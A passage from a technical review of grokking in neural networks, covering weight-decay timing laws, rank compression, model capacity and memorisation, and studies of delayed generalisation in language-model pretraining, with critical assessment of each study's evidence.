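| 0.01 or less | 0 of 20 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – |

The law gets the overall pattern right, in that more weight decay makes grokking happen earlier, until the decay is so strong that the network can no longer memorise properly. The failures at weight decays of 0.01 and below are weak evidence, because those runs lasted only 15,000 steps and the law implies a much longer wait. The law also held on a task called sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether a few chosen bits contain an odd number of ones. The norm in that task was larger at the end than at memorisation, so the law predicts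 no delay, and none of the 15 runs had one.

The measurements fit the law only loosely. Raising the weight decay tenfold made grokking six times faster rather than ten, which Truong and colleagues attribute to changes in the norms. If the grokking time were inversely proportional to the learning rate, their product would be constant, but it rose from 1.68 to 10.04 as the learning rate fell. Modular multiplication is harder to reconcile with the law. Its delay modulo 97 was 3,320 steps, three and a half times that of addition, and Truong and colleagues attribute this to its larger memorisation norm. But the larger norm raises the logarithm in their formula only from 2.64 to about 3.2, which would lengthen the delay by about a fifth.

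The law's forecasts of the delay in 60 runs of a single task were off by 34.6 per cent on average, and 57 of them were too long. That is accurate enough for deciding how long to keep a run going. The law is less useful as a general theory of grokking, because it does not cover networks that grok without weight decay. It also fits badly with Mehendale and Chopra's simple network, where weight decay hardly affected the timing.

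### Delays in linear models

All these explanations were developed for networks that eventually learn something new, but linear models can also generalise late. A linear model has much less to learn, because at every stage of training it only multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, perhaps with a constant. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) gives the first complete proof of grokking for ridge regression, which fits a linear formula to data while penalising large weights.

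The way researchers score answers can create part of the effect. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, solved the training of a linear network exactly and showed that a sharp rise in accuracy "can simply be an artifact of the accuracy measure". Suppose an answer counts as correct once its error is below 0.01, and the error on new examples starts at 0.64 and halves every 1,000 steps. Accuracy stays at zero for 6,000 steps and then rises sharply, although the error halves at the same rate throughout.

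Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, describe a delay that does not come from scoring. They train a model to separate two classes of points with a straight line, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. Early on, all the training points influence the line, and it soon has roughly the right direction. Later, the points nearest the boundary have the most influence. If one class has more of these points, they push the line away from its correct position, and accuracy on new points close to the boundary falls to 50 per cent.

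The line's distance from its proper position is |b|/‖w‖, where b is the constant and ‖w‖ is the norm of the weights. The constant settles at a fixed value while the weights grow only logarithmically, so the distance shrinks very slowly. In some runs, accuracy recovered only after about a million passes through the data. There was no delay when both classes had the same number of points near the boundary.

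This delay appeared only when Vedantam and colleagues tested the model on points crowded near the boundary. On ordinary test points, accuracy was close to perfect within about 100 passes, and they report that they "do not observe grokking in its usual form". Even so, the result shows that a long plateau followed by success can come from a line moving slowly into place, so the shape of a learning curve is not evidence that a model has found a hidden algorithm. For modular addition, that evidence came from analysing the network's internal workings.

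### Rank compression

In another group of explanations, the network generalises because training simplifies it. One measure of simplicity is the rank of a weight matrix, the table of weights that connects one layer to the next. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the matrix can pass on information. A matrix whose rows are all multiples of the same row has rank 1, however large it is.

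Trained matrices seldom have an exactly low rank, because many directions carry a little. Mehendale and Chopra therefore used the effective rank. They took the strength of the matrix in each direction as a share of the total, s₁, s₂ and so on, and calculated

effective rank = exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ)

Two equally strong directions give 2. If one has 90 per cent of the strength and the other 10 per cent, the result is about 1.4.

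Earlier researchers had seen the effective rank fall around the time a network groks, but it was unclear which caused which. The timing in the 29 transformers that grokked gives a first indication. They all memorised their training pairs almost at once but generalised at very different times. In one of the main weight matrices, the effective rank fell fastest about 900 steps after the network reached 95 per cent accuracy on new pairs, whether it got there early or late. From step 4,000 onwards, the rank dropped by about 60 per cent in these networks, compared with 15 to 23 per cent in the seven that memorised but never generalised.

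The fall began about 1,900 steps before accuracy reached 95 per cent, but accuracy already averaged 34 per cent and was rising, so timing alone cannot show whether the fall caused the improvement. To test this, Mehendale and Chopra limited the number of directions a matrix could use from the start of training by writing it as the product of two narrower ones. The matrices they capped were the embedding, which turns each number into the network's internal code, and the one that feeds the layer of neurons after attention. Splitting a matrix changes training even without a cap, and in the simple network this alone made grokking seven to eight times faster, so they compared the capped transformers with ones that had a split matrix and all 128 directions.

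| Directions allowed | Grokked, embedding capped | Grokked, neuron inputs capped |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (no limit) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 32 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 16 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 8 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A finished network needs only about 8 directions in its embedding and 13 in the other matrix, so most of these caps left enough room for the solution. Even so, capping the embedding stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking. If low rank caused generalisation, imposing it beforehand should have helped. A network seems to need spare directions while it is finding the rule, but not afterwards.

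The individual figures are rough because each cap had only five runs. The result for 24 directions, for example, was better than for 32. A hard limit is also a cruder intervention than gradual simplification, but Mehendale and Chopra also tried a gentler penalty in the simple network. It lowered the effective rank well before the network generalised, yet delayed grokking from about 12,700 steps to 16,200. They conclude that compression is a signature of grokking and not its cause, at least for modular arithmetic. Their result does not refute circuit efficiency, which concerns the size of the weights and not the number of directions.

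### What produces or removes the delay

- Large starting weights or a large multiplier on the output lengthen the delay, and reducing either shortens it. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) adds two equivalent remedies, scaling up the target values and scaling down the inputs.
- Starting features that suit the task let a network generalise at once. A delay needs features that suit it badly, but not so badly that the available data cannot correct them.
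- With too few training examples a network only memorises, and with plenty it improves on training and test data together. Grokking happens in between.
- Moderate weight decay usually shortens the delay, and very strong weight decay prevents generalisation. Some networks grok with none.
- Holding the weight norm at a small constant value nearly removes the delay in modular addition.
- An all-or-nothing score, or a test made up of borderline cases, can produce a delay in a model that has no new rule to find.

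## How model and data size decide whether grokking happens

A network can grok only if it memorises its training examples before it finds the rule, so it needs enough capacity to store them individually. Capacity is the number of bits of arbitrary information a network can hold in its parameters. In the experiments so far, capacity limits when grokking is possible, and the speed of learning determines whether it happens.

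### Measuring capacity with random text

A language model that correctly completes "2¹⁰⁰ =" may have stored the answer or calculated it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the information a model holds about its training data into generalisation, which is information about the process that produced the data, such as the rules of arithmetic or grammar, and unintended memorisation, which is information about the particular dataset.

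They measure memorisation by compression. A model that predicts a text well can also shorten it, because a text to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to write down. If p is one in 1,024, the text takes 10 bits. Morris and colleagues compare the trained model with a reference model, which has learned from far more text and so stands in for general knowledge:

memorised bits = log₂( max(p_model, p_ref) / p_ref )

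If a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the trained one, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of it. If the reference model predicts the passage just as well, as it should when the passage is a simple sum, the trained model has memorised zero bits.

Morris and colleagues measured the most a model can store by training transformers on random data, which has no patterns to generalise from. They generated sequences of 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from a list of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704, and a model can compress a sequence only by memorising it. They trained transformers with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters on datasets of different sizes. As the dataset grew, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, it levelled off at about 25 million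 bits, the equivalent of some 35,700 complete sequences.

Morris and colleagues estimate that such models have a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters, so most of the extra bits did not add capacity. These figures are lower limits, because training may not find the best way to store information in the parameters.

### Another use of the word "grokking"

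Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text with duplicates carefully removed. With real text, a model can lower its loss by memorising passages or by learning patterns that many passages share. The loss on new text rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity. Once the dataset exceeded that capacity, the loss fell quickly and unintended memorisation declined.

They write that "grokking" begins at this point. Their chart compares separate models, each at the end of its training, on datasets from small to large, so the word does not refer here to a delay in training time. This pattern is more often called double descent, in which the test loss falls, rises and then falls again as the model or the dataset grows. They suggest that a model without room for every example must share information between examples, and that this sharing produces generalisation.

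Grokking, as Power and colleagues use the term, requires the opposite condition, a model with spare capacity. A natural guess is that it begins as soon as the model's capacity exceeds the information in the training set.

### A race between memorising and generalising

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) tested that guess on two-layer transformers trained on half of the modular division table. They used ten primes between 97 and 139 as the modulus, varied the number of parameters by changing the networks' width, and ran every combination with ten random seeds.

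For division modulo 113, the table has 113 × 112 = 12,656 cells, because division by zero is impossible. The network trains on half of them, or 6,328. It chooses each answer from 115 symbols, the 113 numbers and two signs, so an arbitrary answer carries log₂ 115, or about 6.85 bits, and the training answers hold at most about 43,300 bits. In tests on random data, Song and Ye's transformers stored about 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network needs about 55,000 parameters to memorise the training half of the table.

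The figure of 0.785 is less than a quarter of what Morris and colleagues found. Song and Ye used strong weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network at each training step. Both make it harder for the network to memorise arbitrary answers, which probably accounts for some of the gap. Capacity in this sense depends on the training method as well as the number of parameters.

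The guess was wrong, because networks with room to memorise the training answers did not always memorise them first. Memorising the answers for division modulo 107 takes about 49,000 parameters, but even with about 137,000, at least one of the ten runs generalised with no delay.

Song and Ye therefore measured how long each process takes. The memorisation time is the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99 per cent accuracy on random examples, which carry as much information as the training half of the division table but follow no rule. The generalisation time is the number of epochs the same kind of network needs to reach 99 per cent on the held-out half of the real table. If memorising takes less time than generalising, the network should grok, fitting its training cells before it generalises.

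They counted a delay whenever a network reached 98 per cent on the held-out cells later than it reached 99 per cent on the training cells. A model size counted as consistently grokking only if all ten seeds showed a delay. As the networks grew, they went through three regimes:

- The smallest networks underfitted, doing badly on training and held-out cells alike for all 5,000 epochs.
- Somewhat larger networks generalised immediately. They would have needed longer to memorise the answers than to learn division.
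- Larger networks still could memorise faster than they could generalise, and they grokked.

The order follows from how the two times depend on size. Memorisation time depends mainly on the capacity fraction f, which is the information in the training answers divided by the model's capacity. Over the sizes that Song and Ye measured, it was roughly

T_mem ≈ 12.07 · exp(11.1 f)

With the modulus 113, a network of 110,000 parameters has a capacity fraction of 0.5, which gives a memorisation time of about 3,100 epochs. Doubling the parameters halves the fraction and cuts memorisation time to about 190 epochs, while generalisation time falls by only slightly more than half. Memorisation is therefore slower than generalisation in smaller networks, but it speeds up so much more with added parameters that it becomes the faster of the two.

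Larger networks thus learn the rule sooner, even though they are the ones that show a delay. This partly supports the idea that an ability can seem to emerge with size because large models grok sooner. But the small networks here either failed to fit the training cells or learned the rule without a delay, so they were not in a long memorising phase that precedes grokking.

Across the ten primes, the size at which the two measured times were equal (the crossing) had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which consistent grokking began, where 1 means exactly the same order. The crossing also predicted the start of grokking better than capacity alone. However, grokking typically began at a size about 32 per cent below the crossing, so Song and Ye's method needs a correction before it can give a usable estimate. The test is also not fully independent, because the generalisation time and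 the delay both come from the same record of held-out accuracy.

### A table too large to grok

Song and Ye next fitted a formula to each time and extended both to larger primes. For a network with P parameters and a modulus p, the formulas were:

T_gen = 8.02 × 10⁸ · p^(−0.452) · P^(−1.11)

T_mem = 2.94 · exp(15.5 f)

The second formula has different constants from the earlier one because Song and Ye fitted it over a different range of capacity fractions. For modulus 113, the two times are equal at about 240,000 parameters.

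The amount of information in the table grows slightly faster than the square of the modulus. Memorising a larger table quickly takes a larger network, but a larger network also generalises faster. Setting the two formulas equal and writing x for 15.5f gives

x − 1.11 ln x = R(p)

where R(p) collects everything that depends only on the modulus. The left side is never less than about 0.99, its value at x = 1.11. The right side falls as the modulus grows, and it reaches that minimum at p ≈ 168. For any larger prime the equation has no solution, so generalising should be faster than memorising at every model size, and no network should grok consistently. The uncertainty is wide, with a 95 per cent interval from 149 to 193.

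The trend held when Song and Ye trained networks on larger primes. As the primes grew, the range of model sizes that consistently grokked narrowed, and at 193, 197 and 199 no size they tried showed a delay in every one of the ten runs. Grokking returned at 197 when they trained on less of the table, which makes memorising easier and the rule harder to find. It began at about 760,000 parameters with 40 per cent of the table, and at about 107,000 with 25 per cent.

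Five combinations of prime and model size above 168, at primes 173, 181 and 191, still grokked in every run, so 168 is not a real boundary. When Song and Ye measured the two times directly for six primes from 173 to 197, the curves crossed in all six cases, although the formulas have no crossing there. The criterion for consistent grokking is also strict. One network size at 197 failed it only because two of its ten runs had no delay.

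Most of these delays were also very short. Song and Ye count even a one-epoch gap as grokking. In 24 combinations they repeated on different hardware, the shortest delay across seeds was at most 16 epochs, or roughly 300 training steps. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed needed around 10,000 steps to generalise. Song and Ye's results are therefore better evidence about where a delay first appears than about what makes it long.

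They measured training accuracy during each epoch, while dropout was switching off parts of the network, and held-out accuracy afterwards with the whole network active. When they scored the random-label runs with the whole network active, memorisation appeared two to fourteen times faster. Some networks that seemed to generalise immediately may therefore have fitted their training cells earlier than recorded.

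The prediction was less reliable when other settings changed. With different strengths of weight decay, the crossing could be compared with the start of grokking in only 19 of 42 cases, and grokking typically began at little more than a third of the predicted size. Tests with deeper networks and different starting weights produced too few usable cases to support a conclusion.

### Circuit competition at different sizes

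Huang, Hu and colleagues had earlier reached a similar conclusion in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024). They built on the circuit-efficiency theory of Varma and colleagues, on which a network moves from memorising to generalising when the general circuit needs smaller weights than the memorising one. To study how model size affects the competition between the two circuits, they trained one-layer transformers of different widths on addition modulo 113.

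Wider networks could memorise more random answers, as expected, but they needed fewer examples to generalise. A network of width 64 reached nearly perfect accuracy on new pairs after training on 3,000 examples, while one of width 32 needed 4,000.

Huang and colleagues plotted both quantities against model size, which gave two crossing curves and four kinds of training:

| Kind of training | Condition | Result |
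|---|---|---|
| Progression | The training set is too large to memorise | The network memorises part of it, then learns some of the rule, and accuracy on old and new pairs rises together |
| Ungrokking | The network can memorise everything, and there are too few examples to favour the rule | It only memorises |
| Semi-grokking | The number of examples is close to the critical value | It generalises partly, and late |
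| Grokking | The network can memorise everything, and there are enough examples to favour the rule | It generalises fully, and late |

In progression, the network starts to generalise before it has fitted its training data, so reducing the training loss still directly favours learning the rule. Its weight norm grew during this change, whereas the norm of the grokking networks shrank. The two may look alike on a chart of held-out accuracy, since both can show a late rise.

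The framework also explains when double descent occurs. With 2,600 training examples, the narrowest networks learned part of the rule because they could not memorise all the examples. Networks of width 24 to 40 could memorise them all, and their accuracy on new pairs fell to zero. Wider networks began to generalise again. With 4,000 or more examples, accuracy rose with size because memorising was no longer the better solution at any width. Huang and colleagues correctly predicted that a harder rule would bring back the dip in accuracy. At 3,000 examples, where addition had shown only a shallow dip, accuracy on (a + b)² modulo 113 fell to zero at width 24.

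Capacity matters more in Huang and colleagues' account than in Song and Ye's. According to Huang and colleagues, a network with enough examples groks once it is large enough to memorise them all, but Song and Ye found networks with ample capacity that generalised at once. This may be largely because Huang and colleagues used less data, mostly training on between a fifth and two fifths of the table, while Song and Ye trained on half. A network takes longer to find the rule from fewer examples, so even a fairly small one can memorise them first.

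Huang and colleagues also trained each network on a mix of 3,000 addition examples and 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction examples with random answers. The network could only memorise the subtractions, and while it did so it failed to generalise on addition. Networks solved new sums correctly only when they were about 1,570 times larger than those that could learn addition alone. On a chart of accuracy against model size, addition now looked like an emergent ability.

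The researchers argue that the random answers used up the capacity of the smaller networks, and only a very large network had parameters left over for the rule. In support, they found that setting aside separate parameters for each task reduced the required size. But if capacity were the whole explanation, doubling the number of random examples should have changed the required size, and it hardly did. They also reported the best of only three runs for each setting, so 1,570 is a rough figure. The experiment shows that memorising unrelated data can prevent smaller networks from learning a rule that larger ones learn, but not that this happens in language models, whose data are not half noise.

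### Learning a rule and storing its exceptions

Memorising and generalising compete in these experiments, but a useful model often has to do both. An English speaker, for example, has to learn that most past tenses end in "-ed" and also remember "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a task simple enough to solve exactly. Each example is a list of random numbers labelled +1 or −1. A rule sets most of the labels, according to whether a weighted sum of the numbers is positive. The remaining fraction ε of examples are the "facts", whose labels are set by a coin toss. The learner must recall the facts and also apply the rule to new examples.

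A linear model cannot both learn the rule and memorise the facts well, because it has only one set of weights, and weights that match the rule give the wrong answer for about half of the facts. More regularisation reduces its error on the rule up to a point, and less reduces its error on the facts, but no setting makes both errors low.

A very wide network can do both, even if its hidden features stay random and it trains only its output weights, much as in lazy training. Its response to an input has a linear part, which can follow the rule, and a nonlinear part, which can store individual facts with little effect on other inputs. Farné and colleagues calculate the best ratio of the first part's strength to the second's for a network that minimises squared error:

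r = 1 / √( π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1 )

If 10 per cent of the labels are facts, the best ratio is about 1.03. At 20 per cent it falls to 0.83, because the network needs relatively more of the part that stores facts. At the best ratio, the network recalls every fact without learning the rule any less well, and regularisation cannot improve the result. In one case with 10 per cent facts and about 2.2 examples for every number in the input, a network with the best ratio got 20.8 per cent of new cases wrong. The lowest error any method could achieve on the rule is 20.1 per cent.

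The drawback is that this network's error falls more slowly with more data than an ideal learner's. A hundred times as many examples reduces it about tenfold, instead of a hundredfold. Farné and colleagues leave open whether a network that learns its own features could match the ideal rate and still remember the facts. On a similar problem, Saravanan's *Bayes-Optimal Coexistence via Fact Localizability in Trainable-Feature Decoder-Only Transformers* works out when a transformer with learned features can recall scattered facts exactly and still make the best possible use of the rule. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* studies a rule with a single kind of exception, in which a learner has to infer an order among items and also remember a case that violates it.

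Farné and colleagues also tested the idea on photographs. They trained networks on 6,144 images, labelling cats +1 and dogs −1 and giving 1,228 pictures of cars random labels. They then froze the features and refitted only the output layer with different amounts of regularisation. With random features, the network that best distinguished new cats from new dogs failed to reproduce the random labels of many cars. With the features a four-layer network had learned, the network that did best on cats and dogs still reproduced the label of every car.

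The analysis compares finished models rather than following them through training, so it cannot be used to predict a delay in generalisation. It is still relevant to interpreting evidence of memorisation, because a model that reproduces some of its training data exactly may also have learned the rule that governs the rest.

### What the arithmetic implies for large models

Unlike most networks that grok, large language models are trained on more data than they can memorise. Morris and colleagues give the example of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store about 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per token. If the average token held one bit of information that was unpredictable even with perfect knowledge of the language, the corpus would contain about 500 times as much of this information as the model could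 memorise.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, but the conclusion does not depend on its exact value. Even if all 16 bits of every parameter went into storage, the model would have less than 0.01 bits per training token. A model with so little capacity cannot memorise its whole corpus first and discover the patterns later, so the overfitting from which grokking starts never arises for the corpus as a whole.

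Two further results from Morris and colleagues agree with this. First, they gave their models the first half of 64-token passages and checked how often the models completed them exactly. With a large enough training set, the models completed unseen passages just as often as passages from training. Second, they tried to tell from the loss alone whether a passage had been in the training set, and fitted a formula for how well this works. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 at three dataset sizes, and the measured scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. The formula predicts 0.5, which is no better than guessing, for models trained on 100 tokens per parameter or more, and the Llama model had almost 1,900.

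These results describe the average passage in text without duplicates. A real corpus may contain the same licence text, famous poem or multiplication table thousands of times, and a model need not spread its capacity evenly. The 29 billion bits would be enough to store the answers in about 660,000 training sets like the one for division modulo 113. A model can easily memorise a small set of repeated examples, so for that set it may be in the same position as a small network trained on an arithmetic table. Whether it then groks would depend on how quickly it learns the rule, and Song and Ye's formulas do not cover a network that is learning thousands of other things at once.

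A model may also solve new problems of a rare kind only late in training because it needed more examples, rather than more training steps. If it is trained on its corpus in a single pass, it has seen only a few such problems early on and many more by the end. To distinguish this from grokking, researchers have to know when the model fitted the examples it had already seen.

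## Delayed generalisation while a language model is being trained

Grokking is easy to define for an arithmetic table because the network trains on the same cells repeatedly and the experimenter scores old and new cells in the same way. A language model usually passes through its pretraining corpus about once, so halfway through, half of its training texts are still as new to it as any test question.

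Pretraining also has no matching test set. The model trains on web pages, books and code, but researchers judge it on quiz questions or on whether its programs run correctly. Loss on web text and accuracy on chemistry questions measure different things, so if the first improves before the second, the gap is not necessarily a delay in generalisation. The model also learns many skills at once, and researchers cannot tell from the average loss whether it has mastered spelling but still fails at multiplication.

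### Ten checkpoints of a large model

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, adapted the definition to pretraining and applied it to OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion parameters and public checkpoints. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of the neurons in each layer into blocks called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through all the neurons of each layer. The router and the experts learn together, and nobody assigns subjects to the experts.

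Li and colleagues took ten evenly spaced checkpoints, from step 5,000 to step 1.1 million. They sampled 10,000 training texts from each of four domains (mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry) and measured the loss on every text at every checkpoint. They call a text memorised from a certain step if, at every checkpoint t from then on,

ℓ(t) ≤ ε and |ℓ(t) − ℓ(T)| ≤ δ

Here ℓ is the average loss per token and T is the last checkpoint. The loss has to be low and stay within δ = 0.05 of its final value. The researchers set the limit ε separately for each domain so that 20 to 25 per cent of the texts qualified before the last checkpoint.

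The raw checkpoints follow instructions poorly, so Li and colleagues fine-tuned each one before testing it on benchmark questions. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. They also discarded the 10% of questions that seemed most likely to have appeared in the model's training data.

Li and colleagues found that benchmark scores in each domain began to rise steadily only after enough training texts had met the criterion for memorisation. Mathematics and code needed more such texts than common sense and chemistry. Since the model did not generalise in one delayed jump, they looked for what they call local grokking. They grouped the training texts by the checkpoint at which the model memorised them, and the test questions by the checkpoint from which it answered them reliably. An algorithm then paired the groups one to one, matching their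 content as closely as possible.

In the conference version of the paper, *Grokking in Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2026), they show four pairs from mathematics:

| Texts memorised from step | Paired questions answered reliably from step | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

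They conclude that grokking occurs when large models are pretrained, at different times for different parts of the data, and that harder material takes longer.

### Whether these delays are grokking

Li and colleagues use "memorised" in an unusual sense. One value of ε they tried on the chemistry texts was a loss of 2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5 per cent for the correct next token (e⁻²). At that rate, the chance of reproducing a 50-token passage word for word is about one in 10⁴³, so the model can predict such a text fairly well but cannot recite it. They also chose ε so that a fixed share of texts would qualify, which means the most predictable quarter could count as memorised even in a model that had memorised nothing.

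A more serious problem is that OLMoE had done about 0.5 per cent of its training at step 5,000 of 1.1 million, the first row of the table. If it read each text about once and in random order, it had read almost none of the texts it had supposedly memorised. Low loss on unread text is generalisation in the ordinary sense. Li and colleagues accept that it "reflects the interpolation or composition of learned data" and that earlier studies might have called it generalisation. The delay they report is therefore the time between predicting a kind of text well and answering questions on a similar subject. That delay may be worth knowing about, but unlike grokking, it does not start from overfitting.

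The grouping also affects the shape of the curves. Each test group contains only questions that the model began to answer reliably at one checkpoint, so the group's accuracy has to jump there, even if accuracy over all questions rises smoothly. For the same reason, the loss of each training group has to be flat after that group's checkpoint.

The order of the two events could still be informative, but the groups in the table come from the first four of the ten checkpoints. Li and colleagues concentrated on early groups because these leave more time to see what follows. If every checkpoint had a test group and someone paired the four training groups with four different test groups at random, all four delays would be positive about a quarter of the time. A comparison with random pairings would show how much matching by content adds, but Li and colleagues do not report one.

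Fine-tuning also makes the scores harder to interpret. Before the mathematics test, each checkpoint was fine-tuned for three passes over a set of mathematics problems with answers. A later checkpoint may do better because it learns more from the fine-tuning rather than because it could already solve the problems.

### Routes through the experts

Li and colleagues also studied what changes inside the model while the loss on these texts stays flat, and here their evidence is better. For each text, they listed the experts that the router weighted most heavily in each layer, including enough to account for 70 per cent of its weighting. They then compared texts by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other.

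Early in training, most texts took nearly the same route, so the distances between routes were small. The routes then diverged, but those of related texts moved closer together again after the texts had met the loss criterion. The early layers changed most, while the routes moved further apart in the last layer. A second measure, of how smoothly a single text's route continues from one layer to the next, also kept improving.

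Both measures followed the benchmark scores closely. In the four domains, the correlation with accuracy was between −0.93 and −0.98 for edit distance and between 0.92 and 0.99 for smoothness. For training loss it ranged from −0.07 to 0.79. But each figure comes from fewer than a dozen checkpoints, all from after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. Over that period, anything that changes steadily in one direction, including the step number, will correlate strongly with accuracy.

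Li and colleagues ran several robustness checks:

- They varied the share of the router's weighting from 50 to 80 per cent, the loss limit from 1.5 to 2.0 and δ from 0.03 to 0.05. The edit distance still fell each time.
- They doubled the rank of the LoRA weights, which sets how many there are, for the common-sense test. The correlations hardly changed.
- They compared mathematics texts with code texts. These distances showed no steady fall, so the routes were not simply converging for all texts.
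- They checked whether the evenness of the router's choices could explain the distances. Over 141,530 pairs of texts, it accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation.
- They trained nanoMoE, a much smaller mixture-of-experts model with 55 million parameters, and tested it without any fine-tuning. Its routes changed in the same way, and the correlations with four common-sense benchmarks were about 0.8 to 1 in size.

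The nanoMoE result partly answers the objection about fine-tuning. Together, the checks are fairly convincing evidence that related texts come to share routes late in training. But none of them tests whether the model had memorised the texts, or whether the delays are longer than random pairings would produce.

A theorem in the paper links simpler routing to a better guarantee of generalisation. It applies to a one-layer model with a frozen router and lazily trained experts. OLMoE's router changes throughout training, so the theorem is only loosely connected to the observations.

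### Grammar with and without exact examples

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that Li and colleagues used fine-tuning and had no separate validation set. They used grammar to build a closer equivalent of the original grokking experiment. They trained transformers with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps (about 200 million tokens) and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps.

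The test was BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of English sentence pairs. Each pair contains an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". The model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

From each pair, Muckatira and colleagues extracted a critical phrase, the shortest stretch of words that contains the contrast and the context needed to judge it. Here the two versions are "this sketch" and "this sketches". If either version appeared word for word in the training text during the 2,000 steps, they put the pair in the exposed group. They treated this group as the training set and the remaining, unexposed pairs as the validation set. The lag is the number of steps between the model reaching 80 per cent accuracy on the exposed group and reaching 80 per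 cent on the unexposed group.

They kept only grammar sets in which they could measure a lag. Of the 67 sets, 19 were too easy for the models from the start, and the models never reached 80 per cent on another 27. Further requirements, such as at least 100 exposed pairs, left six sets.

Any division of the pairs could produce some lag by accident. Muckatira and colleagues therefore divided each set at random 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes the same, and counted how often the random lag was at least as long as the real one. These are the results for three runs of the 60-million-parameter model:

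| Grammar set | Exposed / unexposed pairs | Lag in steps | Runs with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, set 1 ("this sketch") | 873 / 127 | 500, 200, 100 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner and noun, set 2 | 883 / 117 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, set 1 ("Paula references") | 383 / 617 | 500, 300, 400 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, set 2 ("students perform") | 476 / 524 | 300, 900, – | 2 of 2 |
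| Irregular verb forms ("the mushroom went") | 234 / 766 | 500, 600, 500 | 3 of 3 |
| "There is soon to be" | 254 / 681 | 500, 400, 400 | 3 of 3 |

In the missing run, the unexposed group never reached 80 per cent. Five of the six sets had a significant lag in at least two runs, so group size alone does not explain the lag. The 35- and 130-million-parameter models generally showed the same order.

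The cause of the lag is less clear. A phrase that appears word for word in 200 million tokens probably consists of common words, and a model may learn common words first. Random splits do not control for this, because they mix common and rare words in both groups. A better control would match the groups for word frequency.

The definition of exposure is also loose. Muckatira and colleagues searched the whole 2,000-step window, so a phrase counts as exposed even if it first appeared in training after the model had started getting the pair right. Matches with the unacceptable version count too, although the matching words may be grammatical in context. For example, "student perform" is wrong in "The student perform" but correct in "helped the student perform".

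A model may handle a phrase it has never seen without having worked out a rule for itself. A model that has never read "this sketch" may have read "this drawing" and "this picture" hundreds of times. Muckatira and colleagues state that the unexposed pairs do not involve unseen grammar. Success on them rules out recall of the exact phrase, but the model could still be imitating similar phrases.

This lag also differs from classical grokking because the model was still far from fitting its training text. The training loss was 7.59 at step 100 and 4.00 at step 2,000, and the later figure corresponds to a typical probability of about 2 per cent for the correct next token. Accuracy on exposed and unexposed pairs rose during the same short period, with the unexposed pairs a few hundred steps behind, whereas in classical grokking accuracy on unseen examples stays flat long after the model has mastered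 the training examples.

A continuous measure also shows a fairly gradual improvement. For the first determiner set, Muckatira and colleagues subtracted the log-probability of the unacceptable sentence from that of the acceptable one. The average difference was −2.34 at step 200, −0.82 at step 400, 0.57 at step 600 and 3.12 at the end of training. At first, the model usually gave a higher probability to the unacceptable sentence.

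On most sets, the smallest model reached 80 per cent on unexposed pairs before the largest did. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that a small model learns general patterns sooner because its capacity is limited. But they trained the largest model at half the learning rate, which could by itself have slowed it.

Attention from the noun back to its determiner rose by about 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, in one part of an early layer of the 60-million-parameter model. The effective rank of the difference in activity between acceptable and unacceptable sentences rose after the transition, whereas the effective rank of the weights fell in the arithmetic networks of Mehendale and Chopra. The two studies do not conflict, because they measured different things, but compression is evidently not a general sign that a model has started to generalise.

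### How finished language models add

Test scores alone cannot show what a model has learned. Addition is a useful case to examine further because work on small networks suggests what to look for. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three pretrained models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent. Models of this size are easily large enough to store 10,000 answers, so these scores do not rule out memorisation.

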